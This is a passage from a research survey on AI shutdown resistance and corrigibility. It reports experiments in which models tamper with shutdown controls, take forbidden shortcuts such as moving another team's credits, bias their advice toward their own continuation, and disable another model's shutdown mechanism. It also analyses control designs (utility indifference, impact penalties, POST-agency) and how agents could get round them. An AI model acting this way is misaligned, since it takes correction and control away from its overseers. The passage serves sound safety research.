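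The author replied that the difference was crucial. If people can set the model's goal in each conversation, they can also add a constraint that overrides the goal, such as a rule that shutdown always comes first. The critic, like Hibbard, doubted that anyone could guard against every harmful means one at a time. Another participant asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the interference. The answer was no, because the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

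That concession supports the critic. Google DeepMind's fix worked because someone already knew shutdown was the problem and wrote an instruction about it. If a model had found a different way to finish its task that nobody had thought of, it would have had no such instruction to follow.

The critic also seems right about how often a model would resist. If a model is in the middle of some task 95% of the time, it has a reason to resist 95% of randomly timed shutdowns, and a standing drive would add only the remaining 5%. The larger difference is in preparation, because a model with a standing drive has a reason to use today's task to protect itself next month, for example by storing a copy of itself somewhere safe, while a model that is only trying to finish today's task has no reason to protect itself beyond today. This difference shrinks as tasks get longer, and it would be small for a model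 asked to run a company for ten years.

The source of the goal also matters. Another commenter suggested replacing the maths problems with a goal built into the model by further training. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case. The goal would then persist across conversations, and users could not remove it by rewriting their instructions.

### Removing the use, or removing the task

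The clearest 2026 test, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko), varied how useful a forbidden shortcut was. It gave ten models seven jobs of the kind a remote office assistant might do. In one, the model had to submit an analysis before its computer was taken out of service. In another, it had to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing an online service. Every job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or moving credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

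Four of the conditions, with 210 runs in each, bear directly on the dispute:

| Shortcut | Approved procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | Works | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 1 |

The models used the shortcut most when nothing else would complete the task, and almost never when it did not help. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, and adding existential framing did not raise the rate either. We would expect this pattern if the shortcut was a means of finishing the task rather than a drive. The researchers reviewed the runs and judged that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the approved procedure first.

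Several of the shortcuts had nothing to do with staying on, so the totals measure a general willingness to break rules to complete a task. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. When the budget procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Both models had the same incentive, so the incentive alone does not predict what a model will do.

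In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models without giving them a task to finish. They asked each model whether an organisation should replace its AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that role but switching when it was the replacement.

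Thirteen of the models reversed their advice in this way in more than 40% of cases. A fast version of Grok 4 did so in 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 3.5%. When playing the old system, models objected to the cost and risk of switching, but they dismissed the same objections when playing the new one. When the researchers asked for a neutral judgement, the models mostly agreed with the answers they had given as the new system. The distortion therefore came mainly from playing the system facing removal.

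Task completion cannot explain this, because there was no task to complete. A drive to survive could, but the model could also have been defending the old system as a debater defends an assigned side, without caring what happened to it. Researchers could test this by telling the model that it works for the old system's manufacturer, instead of telling it that it is the old system. If it reversed its advice just as often, the reversals would have nothing to do with its own survival.

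Letting a model reason at length before answering also reduced the bias. One small model, Qwen3-8B, reversed its advice in 86% of cases without this reasoning and 42% with it. That drop would be surprising if a stable drive caused the bias, though Migliarini and colleagues warn that models which reason more may also recognise the test and give the answer the researchers seem to want. A low score does not always show good judgement either. In a version with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse test scores.

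### How newer models respond

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and asked seven recent models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on which of three collections the recordings came from. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of cases in each collection.

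Of six kinds of shutdown request, the models complied most often with the one that said the task had been cancelled. This fits the view that they keep running to finish the task, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. Some models that refused had already confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, the model Kimi K3 asked to postpone a shutdown because it had completed its work but not yet submitted it.

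Other refusals had a different cause, which was distrust of orders the model could not verify. In an earlier version of the experiment without signatures, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests on one collection, compared with none when it could check signatures. It also ignored 31 of 32 false shutdown requests that researchers had hidden in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them. A model that distrusts unverified orders will look resistant in an experiment that gives it no way to verify them, whether or not it has any interest in staying on.

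In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied such causes on a larger scale, varying 12 features of 11 environments over more than 600,000 runs. It found that about half of the changes in unauthorised behaviour came from features that would matter to an agent pursuing goals. The most influential were whether the model had an explicit goal and whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted. Threats to the model's continued operation had less influence. The other half came from features such as the wording of instructions, though the even split partly reflects which features the researchers chose to vary. AISI concludes that the models act somewhat as though they had goals at odds with their users', but that this does not fully describe them.

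Some interference with shutdown seems to be neither a way to finish a task nor a sign of a drive for the model's own survival. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled a mechanism for shutting down another model it had worked with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the instructions had not stressed the importance of completing any task. Gemini was not protecting itself, so the same cause might also explain some cases in which models protect themselves.

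Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, studied what "itself" refers to for a language model. They trained models on statements that defined "I" but expressed no preferences. One definition was that the model is its weights, the exact set of numbers inside it, and ends when no copy of them exists. The researchers then proposed changes that would not affect the model's work and let the model decide, so refusing would neither protect a task nor disobey an order.

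In one paper, models became 8 to 52 percentage points more likely to refuse anything that would end what they had learned to identify with. The paper's results for individual models give different averages, from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 43, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Another comparison is more informative. Models that had learned to identify with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. Untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time in the same two cases. The models were answering hypothetical questions, not trying to prevent a shutdown. But their answers suggest that training could give a model a lasting preference about its own survival by teaching it what it is, even if survival had never helped it complete a task.

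## Hibbard's two-stage agent: safety by getting the utility function right

Google DeepMind's instructions about shutdown worked only because someone had already identified the problem, whereas Hibbard wanted a remedy that did not depend on a list of problems. If an agent acts only to raise expected utility, designers can rule out theft, spying and sabotage together by giving it a utility function that these actions would not increase. Hibbard's 2012 paper proposes building such an agent in two stages. First, a learner that does not act in the world works out what people value. An acting agent then uses what the learner found.

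Hibbard did not expect people to write their values down accurately. In one experiment he describes in his book, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which they preferred, and sometimes secretly handed them the one they had not picked. Many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. He compares the problem to translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs built on linguists' rules. A machine might learn values in the same way, but only a powerful machine could learn them accurately, and it would be dangerous until it had done so.

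### A learner that can only report

The learner keeps only one part of Hibbard's framework, the search for a program that explains the history so far. It studies a record of how people behaved over a period its designers choose, then finds and reports the best program. A useful record has to include conversations with people, but the learner can't hold these itself because that would be acting. Instead, many separate AI systems, which Hibbard calls surrogates, hold them.

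He then proves that the learner will report its model accurately and do nothing else. Each program q gets a score, P(h₀ | q) × ρ(q), which is the probability q gives to the record h₀, adjusted for the length of q. Hibbard treats the score as the learner's implicit utility function and the report as its only action.

1. The score depends only on the record and the program.
2. The record is complete before the learner compares any programs, so its report cannot change the record.
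3. The learner can therefore get the highest score only by finding and reporting the best program.
4. It makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report for its effect on the people who read it.

The proof works for the learner as Hibbard defines it, but the utility function contributes little to the result. The learner is safe because it has no action that would let it take other people's computers. If designers gave the same utility function to an agent with many possible actions and limited computing power, that agent would find better programs by taking those computers, so it would have the same reason as the pi machine to take them.

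A practical learner would also have to search differently, because the full search would involve too many programs. Hibbard shows that the full search would eventually finish. A program that lists the recorded observations explains the record perfectly, and each extra bit of length divides a program's prior probability by four, so no program longer than the list can score higher. If the list took 20 bits, the learner would have about 2 million programs to check. That number rises to about 2 × 10³⁰¹ for a list of 1,000 bits, and a record of human society would be far longer.

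The proof does not cover the surrogates, which Hibbard requires to be safe and about as intelligent as people. In his book, Hibbard argues that they would not pose the same threat as a system that knew everyone, because each would talk to only one person and never to another surrogate. But the project can't begin until somebody has built many safe, human-level AI systems, which is much of what it was meant to achieve.

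The proof also covers only one report, but Hibbard wants the acting agent to learn a new model regularly, perhaps at every step. By then, its own actions will have shaped the record it learns from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system which maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

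Their own proposal, Scientist AI, resembles Hibbard's learner. It would learn from a fixed set of data and answer questions without pursuing goals. They also consider whether the best explanation of the data might contain a hidden agent with its own aims, but they think this unlikely, partly because instructions for such an agent would make the explanation longer. Ten extra bits would make an explanation 1,024 times less probable before the data is taken into account. Under Hibbard's prior, which penalises length more heavily, the factor would be about a million.

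Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and consider predictors that real training might produce, including imperfect ones. They prove an upper limit on the probability of ending up with a dangerous one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply this share. With made-up values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The theorem doesn't prove either claim. Their guarantee also doesn't cover agents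 that people build on top of the predictor, such as Hibbard's acting agent.

### Asking simulated people about the future

The acting agent uses the learner's model to work out the utility of each future it might bring about:

1. It predicts a future that could follow from its actions.
2. It lets a simulated version of each person, as that person is today, explore an interactive picture of this future.
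3. Each simulated person rates the future from 0 to 1. (Simulated parents answer for young children.)
4. The agent adjusts the ratings to give more weight to improvements for dissatisfied people, and averages them.

The agent then chooses its actions using Hibbard's usual equations. Hibbard compares the procedure to "one person, one vote" because everyone's ratings have the same upper and lower limits.

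He asks people as they are today because an agent that relied on future people's ratings could raise its utility by changing the people. In this made-up example, the second plan wins if the people who have lived through it are the judges:

| Plan | Rating by people afterwards | Rating by people today |
|---|---|---|
| Improve medical care | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alter everyone's brain so that anything pleases them | 1.0 | 0.05 |

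In an earlier proposal, from 2001, Hibbard suggested that machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such a machine might alter people to make them express more happiness.

The list of people is fixed for a similar reason. Suppose ten people rate the present at 0.6, and the agent could create 90 new people who rate everything at 1, but doing so would lower the original ten people's ratings to 0.3. If everyone counted, the average would rise to (10 × 0.3 + 90 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.93. If only the original ten count, the average would fall to 0.3, so the agent doesn't create the new people.

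The utility function also needs a rule for people who die. If two people give ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. An agent that left the dead out of its calculation could raise the average to 0.9 by killing the unhappier person. Hibbard instead counts dead people with a rating of 0, so the killing would lower the average to 0.45.

The adjustment in step 4 uses a concave function, which rises more and more slowly as the rating increases. Hibbard doesn't specify one, but f(x) = x(3 − x) ÷ 2 would do. Raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 then adds 0.26 to their adjusted score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.14. Hibbard chose a concave function as a compromise between a plain average and the philosopher John Rawls's view that society should do the most for whoever is worst off. If one person was inconsolable, an agent that maximised only the lowest rating would have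 no reason to help anyone else.

The function allows the agent to sacrifice one person for many. Suppose 100 people all rate the present at 0.7, and a plan would lower one person's rating to 0 and raise everyone else's to 0.72. The average adjusted score would rise from 0.805 to about 0.813, so the agent would carry out the plan. The others could prevent this by giving a low rating to any future in which someone suffers for their benefit, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on how much they cared. Hibbard acknowledges the risk of a tyranny of the majority, and notes that slavery persisted for decades in the United States under a democratic constitution.

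People's values also change, and Hibbard doubts that anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. He therefore has the agent update its list of people and relearn their values from time to time. This happens automatically, so the proofs that a maximiser won't change its own utility function do not apply. But an agent that could foresee an update would have a reason to interfere with it. If people were about to turn against a project they now favour, the agent could raise its present utility by keeping them from changing their minds. This is Bostrom's goal-content integrity, even though the designers meant the agent's goals to change. Hibbard recognised the general problem, which he calls an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. To avoid it, his book proposes a more complicated agent that models itself.

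### Valuing health and still harming it

Hibbard draws two conclusions about safety from the utility function. The first is that if utility increases with human health and well-being, maximising it will not motivate the agent to take unintended instrumental actions that reduce them. This does not follow if utility also increases with something else.

Suppose the pi machine's utility is half human health and half digits computed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine could take over the computers that run a country's hospitals.

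| | Health | Digits | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the hospitals' computers alone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Take them | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

This utility function increases with health, since better health always gives a higher score for the same number of digits. But the machine takes the computers, because the extra digits raise the score more than the loss of people's health lowers it.

If the designers gave health a weight above two thirds, the machine would leave these computers alone. But if another theft would bring the same gain in digits and reduce health by only 0.01, the weight would have to be above about 98% to prevent it. At any weight below 100%, the machine would trade some health for enough digits, and at 100% it would have no reason to compute digits except where they improve health.

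If utility depends on health alone, Hibbard's conclusion is true, but it nearly restates what maximising health means. It also concerns overall health, so the machine could still harm some people if others gained more. However, his acting agent maximises people's ratings rather than their health, and people may value cheap travel or an exciting sport enough to accept some injuries. An agent that respected those preferences might be good to have, but it would sometimes lower human health.

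### Would it cause extinction?

Hibbard's second conclusion is that "no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction". He reasons that every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the acting agent's utility function will too, and the agent's actions have to increase utility.

This would follow if the agent knew exactly what each action would lead to, but it has to take risks. Suppose that, after all the adjustments, the present way of life has a utility of 0.6 at every step, a transformed economy has 0.7, and extinction has 0. Suppose also that transforming the economy carries a 1% risk of extinction.

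Carry on as now: 0.6

Transform the economy: 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.693

The agent takes the risk, and would do so at any probability of extinction up to about 14%, even though extinction has the lowest utility the scale allows and the agent is not mistaken about anyone's ratings.

People who thought a 1% risk too high could have prevented this by rating the two ways of life almost equally. If they rated the present at 0.6, they would have had to rate the transformed economy below about 0.606. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities would reflect their attitude to the risk, because those utilities come from choices between gambles. Hibbard's simulated people instead rate one future at a time, and someone can sincerely rate a richer world at 0.7 without being willing to risk everyone's life for it.

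A mistaken model of the world would be worse. Suppose the agent plans to release a microbe that cleans the oceans and wrongly predicts that the microbe will then die out harmlessly. The simulated people explore a future with clean oceans and rate it highly. The agent hasn't predicted human extinction, so nobody rates it, and its low value doesn't affect the decision.

The learned values could also be wrong, although a serious error about extinction is probably less likely than most. The model would have to misjudge nearly everyone in the same direction, which could happen because no record contains people's reactions to a world without people. If the record was full of people admiring photographs of empty beaches, a poor model might make its simulated people enjoy an empty planet. The simulated people seem more likely to miss subtler disasters. Someone who spent an hour exploring a pleasant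 future city might not notice that its inhabitants no longer had any say in how it was run.

Hibbard admits he cannot prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He also concedes that picturing a future is different from living in it. In his book, he adds that the agent's safety depends on accurate predictions and accurate models of what people value. He assumes the agent will have both because future AI systems will predict the world better than people do.

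### Misspecified goals

A maximiser may choose a bad plan even if its model is right about most plans. For example, the acting agent might compare a million plans and misjudge one in 10,000, predicting a rating of 0.95 where real people would give 0.1. If the best of the other plans would get 0.8, about 100 misjudged plans rank above it, and the agent chooses one of them. A weaker agent that compared only 100 plans would have about a 1% chance of encountering such a mistake.

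Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem in their 2025 paper as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They retell a probably invented story about a factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making enormous numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, it made huge nails that were just as useless. They conclude that a small error in an AI system's goal becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at pursuing it.

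They apply a similar argument to remedies like Hibbard's, though they do not discuss his paper. Suppose designers combine an AI system's main goal with a safety goal, so that the system gains nothing from pursuing harmful instrumental goals. This would work if the designers specified the safety goal perfectly. In practice the two goals will probably conflict, and the system will look for loopholes in the safety goal to achieve the main one. Even goals that sound benign have loopholes. For example, a system could reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases to zero by eliminating all life. So to avoid dangerous instrumental goals this way, designers must still solve the problem of specifying what people want.

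Part of this objection doesn't apply to Hibbard's design. His acting agent has no main goal that could conflict with a safety goal, because people's ratings make up its whole utility function. It also doesn't depend on anyone's written definition of health or harm. But its ratings come from simulated people, who may differ from the real ones, and the agent would exploit the differences without being able to tell they were errors. A list of instrumental goals like Bostrom's could help designers find some of these errors. For example, they could compare how simulated and real people rate a future in which the agent controls most of the world's computers.

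### Remaining uncertain about what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for beneficial machines. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard responded with a short note, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), in which he matches each principle to a part of his 2012 design and welcomes the agreement as a form of vindication. He admits that his 2012 paper should have cited work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. He also calls his concave function "a hack", though he sees no good theoretical alternative.

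The match is close on the first and third principles. On the second, Hibbard says that his agent knows nothing about human preferences until it has learned a model, and that the acting agent takes over only then. The uncertainty comes mostly before the agent acts, because the learner then passes on only the most probable program. Suppose one program has a probability of 60% and implies that people would rate a mood-lifting drug in the water supply at 0.9. Another has a probability of 40% and implies that they would rate it at 0.05. They rate life without the drug at 0.6.

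Use only the most probable program: 0.9, so add the drug

Average over both programs: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, so leave the water alone

Ask people first, at no cost: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

An agent that considers both programs has a reason to ask before it acts, but it loses that reason if it discards the second program, unless the first program itself contains some uncertainty about what people want.

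Scientist AI would consider several explanations at once, and Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to check other AI systems' actions. It would block an action if the probability of violating any plausible interpretation of the safety rules was too high. A 40% chance that people would hate the drug would presumably be enough to block it, whatever the average was. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares them with limits people set in advance. The limits still have to describe harm correctly, but training doesn't push the predictor to look for loopholes in them, because it is never rewarded for what happens after the patch is installed.

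Omohundro also wanted more protection than a good utility function. He compared his chess robot to a human sociopath, and because laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm, he called for similar laws for machines as well as prosocial terms in their utility functions. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) also proposed building AI systems in stages, as ancient builders used a wooden frame to support a stone arch until it could stand by itself. Developers would first prove limited systems safe, then use them to model human values and help design more powerful successors. This is close to Hibbard's plan of learning first and acting later, except that Omohundro wanted a proof of safety at each stage and Hibbard had one only for the learner.

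Hibbard saw a greater danger than unintended behaviour. At the end of his paper, he predicts that AI systems more intelligent than people will probably become tools of military and economic competition, with motives that set them against some human beings. An army might specify its machine's utility function perfectly. If the machine then seized an enemy's computers, its designers would have intended the action and would see no need for the kind of correction Hibbard proposed.

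## The shutdown button and limits on impact: safety by acting on the sub-goals

Hibbard's remedy depends on designers getting the utility function right. People who expect almost any capable machine to resist being switched off can also prepare for mistakes in that function, by removing the reason to resist before they know what the machine will want. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes a scenario in which we aren't sure what an AI system's motives are, so someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the system if it turns against people. This achieves little by itself, because a clever system will try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested making the system indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

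In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the same idea with a shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. It should also avoid deceiving them, repair safety measures that break, and build only machines that are corrigible too.

They rejected the obvious method of adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. A machine that expects its programmers to change its utility function still gains by misleading them, so the penalty only gives it a reason to look for methods that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

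### Putting a price on shutdown

In their model, the machine acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the machine acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button, and the two are difficult to combine.

Suppose a machine gets 10 units of utility from normal operation, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. The machine can change that chance in two ways, and either way it loses 1 unit of utility in lost work. Blocking the button reduces the chance of a press to 10%, and provoking the programmers raises it to 90%. The designers have to decide how much utility the machine gets for shutting down when told to.

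| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If shutting down is worth 0, the machine blocks the button, as the chess robot did. If it is worth 20, the machine tries to get someone to press the button. A machine that can't reach its own button might do something terrible to make people press it. The machine leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduced its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03.

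Even a perfectly chosen value for shutdown can stop working when the value of normal operation changes. Suppose a stroke of luck raises normal operation to 30 while shutdown stays at 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 20 and blocking it is worth 27.1, so the machine blocks it.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's technique recalculates the price for every action. If someone presses the button, the machine gets its utility for shutting down plus a correction:

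correction for action a = (expected normal utility after a if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility after a if somebody presses)

Suppose obeying the button has a shutdown utility of 1 and ignoring it has 0. If the machine leaves the button alone, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so it gets 10 whether or not anyone presses. If it interferes, it gets 9 either way. It therefore leaves the button alone, and would do so however small the loss from interfering. If luck raises the utility of normal operation to 30, the correction rises to 29 and the machine still has no reason to interfere. In the first example, the machine obeys after a press because the correction is already fixed, so obeying scores 1 + 9 and ignoring the button scores 0 + 9.

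Soares and colleagues proved that these results hold for any normal utility function, but they also found two serious faults.

One problem concerns the machines it builds. Suppose the machine is writing software for some cranes. Making the cranes stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work, so normal utility is 9.99 with this feature and 10 without it. If the cranes kept moving after a press, the shutdown utility would be −1,000, but the correction would be 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, bringing the total back to 10. The machine therefore values the runaway cranes at 10 and the safe ones at 9.99, so it leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues proved that the machine will not give up any normal utility, however little, to keep its successors obedient.

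The other fault is that the machine chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the machine values building the arm at 10. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. Philosophers call this managing the news. A machine that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would switch it off.

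The designers also have to define what counts as shutting down. A machine halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of all its equipment at once, but dismantling the building first might keep it running for days.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a later design that was corrigible in simulations of several toy worlds, and gives a mathematical proof that covers a broad range of possible worlds. Its agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function, and when several actions are equally good, it picks one that leaves the function unchanged. Omohundro expected machines to protect their utility functions from their makers, but here the makers want that protection because it also covers the part of the function that deals with the button.

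### Penalising changes in what the machine could do

A shutdown button can't prevent damage done before someone presses it. A factory robot with a badly written reward function, for example, might wreck an expensive machine before anyone can correct it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) wanted to prevent such damage without knowing the correct reward function. They noticed that a broken machine makes nearly every goal involving the factory harder to achieve, probably including the goal its owners should have specified.

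Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each one, it learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), which is how well it could pursue goal i from then on if it took action a in situation s. It then compares every action with doing nothing (∅):

penalty = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ scale

R is the reward the designers wrote, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale is usually the sum of the auxiliary goals' values for doing nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of those goals.

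In a made-up case, a robot has three auxiliary goals: keeping the floor clean, making widgets and moving crates. If it does nothing, their values are 8, 8 and 4, which add up to a scale of 20. The caution setting λ is 0.67, the default in the experiments.

| Action | Reward | Auxiliary values | Penalty ÷ scale | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the widget machine | 0.9 | 8, 7, 4 | 0.05 | **0.87** |
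| Smash through it | 1.0 | 8, 2, 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Take over the factory next door | 1.3 | 14, 14, 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Without the penalty, the robot would take over the factory next door. The takeover gets the largest penalty because extra machinery is useful for all three auxiliary goals. Resources are a convergent sub-goal for the same reason, so the formula can penalise convergent means that nobody has thought to list.

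Penalising increases in the auxiliary values as well as decreases also matters for shutdown. If the operators would switch off a robot that did nothing, hiding from them keeps every auxiliary value higher than it would have been. A penalty for decreases alone would permit this. The disadvantage of penalising increases is that mending a broken machine also counts as a large change, so the robot has a reason to leave it broken.

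Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid games, with 30 auxiliary goals drawn at random. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing its own good work and interfering with a process already under way. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests, and the full method passed all five. In the crate game, five auxiliary goals were enough.

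Simpler versions failed the off-switch test. In one illustration, the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is still worth 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, when it should be 250. The full version fixes this by comparing disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps in a row.

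Another version of the penalty compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. Soares and colleagues had warned that agents might look for this kind of way around a penalty. Turner and colleagues fixed the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but other loopholes may be harder to find than this one, which appeared in a game with a single vase.

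The caution setting, λ, is also hard to choose. In the example, the robot takes over the factory next door if λ is below about 0.47 and does nothing if it is above 18. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with any scores the designers choose and adjusts λ while the system runs. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to recognise those outcomes when they happen.

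### Giving up complete preferences

The table of shutdown prices shows only a narrow range in which the agent neither blocks the button nor wants someone to press it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) traces this to the assumption that the agent has complete preferences. If such an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, making the long one slightly better will make the agent prefer it. He proposes training agents to have a preferential gap instead, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. These agents would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

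He tests the idea on an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can allow its operators to shut it down, or resist at a cost of one paperclip:

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, even though its designers failed completely to give it good values. The agent compares its options separately for early and late shutdown, and in each case allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip. Resisting would only make late shutdown more likely, and the agent has no preference between early and late.

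Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the length of its life. He compares it to a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save for the future, but wouldn't pay for protection against death.

Hibbard's argument against instrumental goals assumed that any framework other than utility maximisation is sub-optimal for an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Thornley deliberately designs an agent whose preferences violate some of those axioms, including independence. This agent is expected to make fewer paperclips than a maximiser would, but its operators want that behaviour, and it isn't a loss by the agent's own preferences.

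John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI safety researchers, argue in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that incomplete preferences tend to become complete, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off than it needed to be. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to the contrary. Thornley's policy for avoiding such losses requires the agent to stick to a plan. Some philosophers think sticking to a plan is irrational, but for engineering purposes it matters only whether a machine can do it.

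Thornley also admits some drawbacks. Suppose an agent wants money for its user and can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will make another $100. Theft makes early shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely. Honest work therefore has an expected return of $100 and theft only $3, but the agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley answers that the agent will then let its operators switch it off and retrain it not to steal, so they have to get only one simple condition right the first time.

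An agent can also resist shutdown by accident. If the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button, the agent builds it there. Blocking the button is then a side effect of making paperclips, and the agent wouldn't look for another way to block it. Thornley recommends installing several buttons in different places. Extra buttons wouldn't help much against an agent that treated staying on as a means to its goal.

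*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains such agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random. The method worked well on simple agents that collected coins in a grid, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends it to language models.

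In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that this measure of success hides a loss. The researchers compare the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose an agent can get 1 coin in two steps, or delay shutdown and get 100 coins in five. An ordinary agent delays shutdown and gets 100. The trained agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet both get a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax, and they have no upper limit. But an agent that prolongs its own operation because it expects to do more good would also resist being switched off when that expectation was wrong, so the tax is hard to avoid without knowing which agents are wrong.

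### Do sub-goals come with limits?

All these designs treat instrumental goals as a source of danger. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, think they could be a model for safe goals. Someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if he still needs to buy cocoa powder, he can't melt the oven or smash the eggs on his way out, because he will need them for the cake. The sub-goal of buying cocoa powder therefore comes with implicit limits that the final goal lacks.

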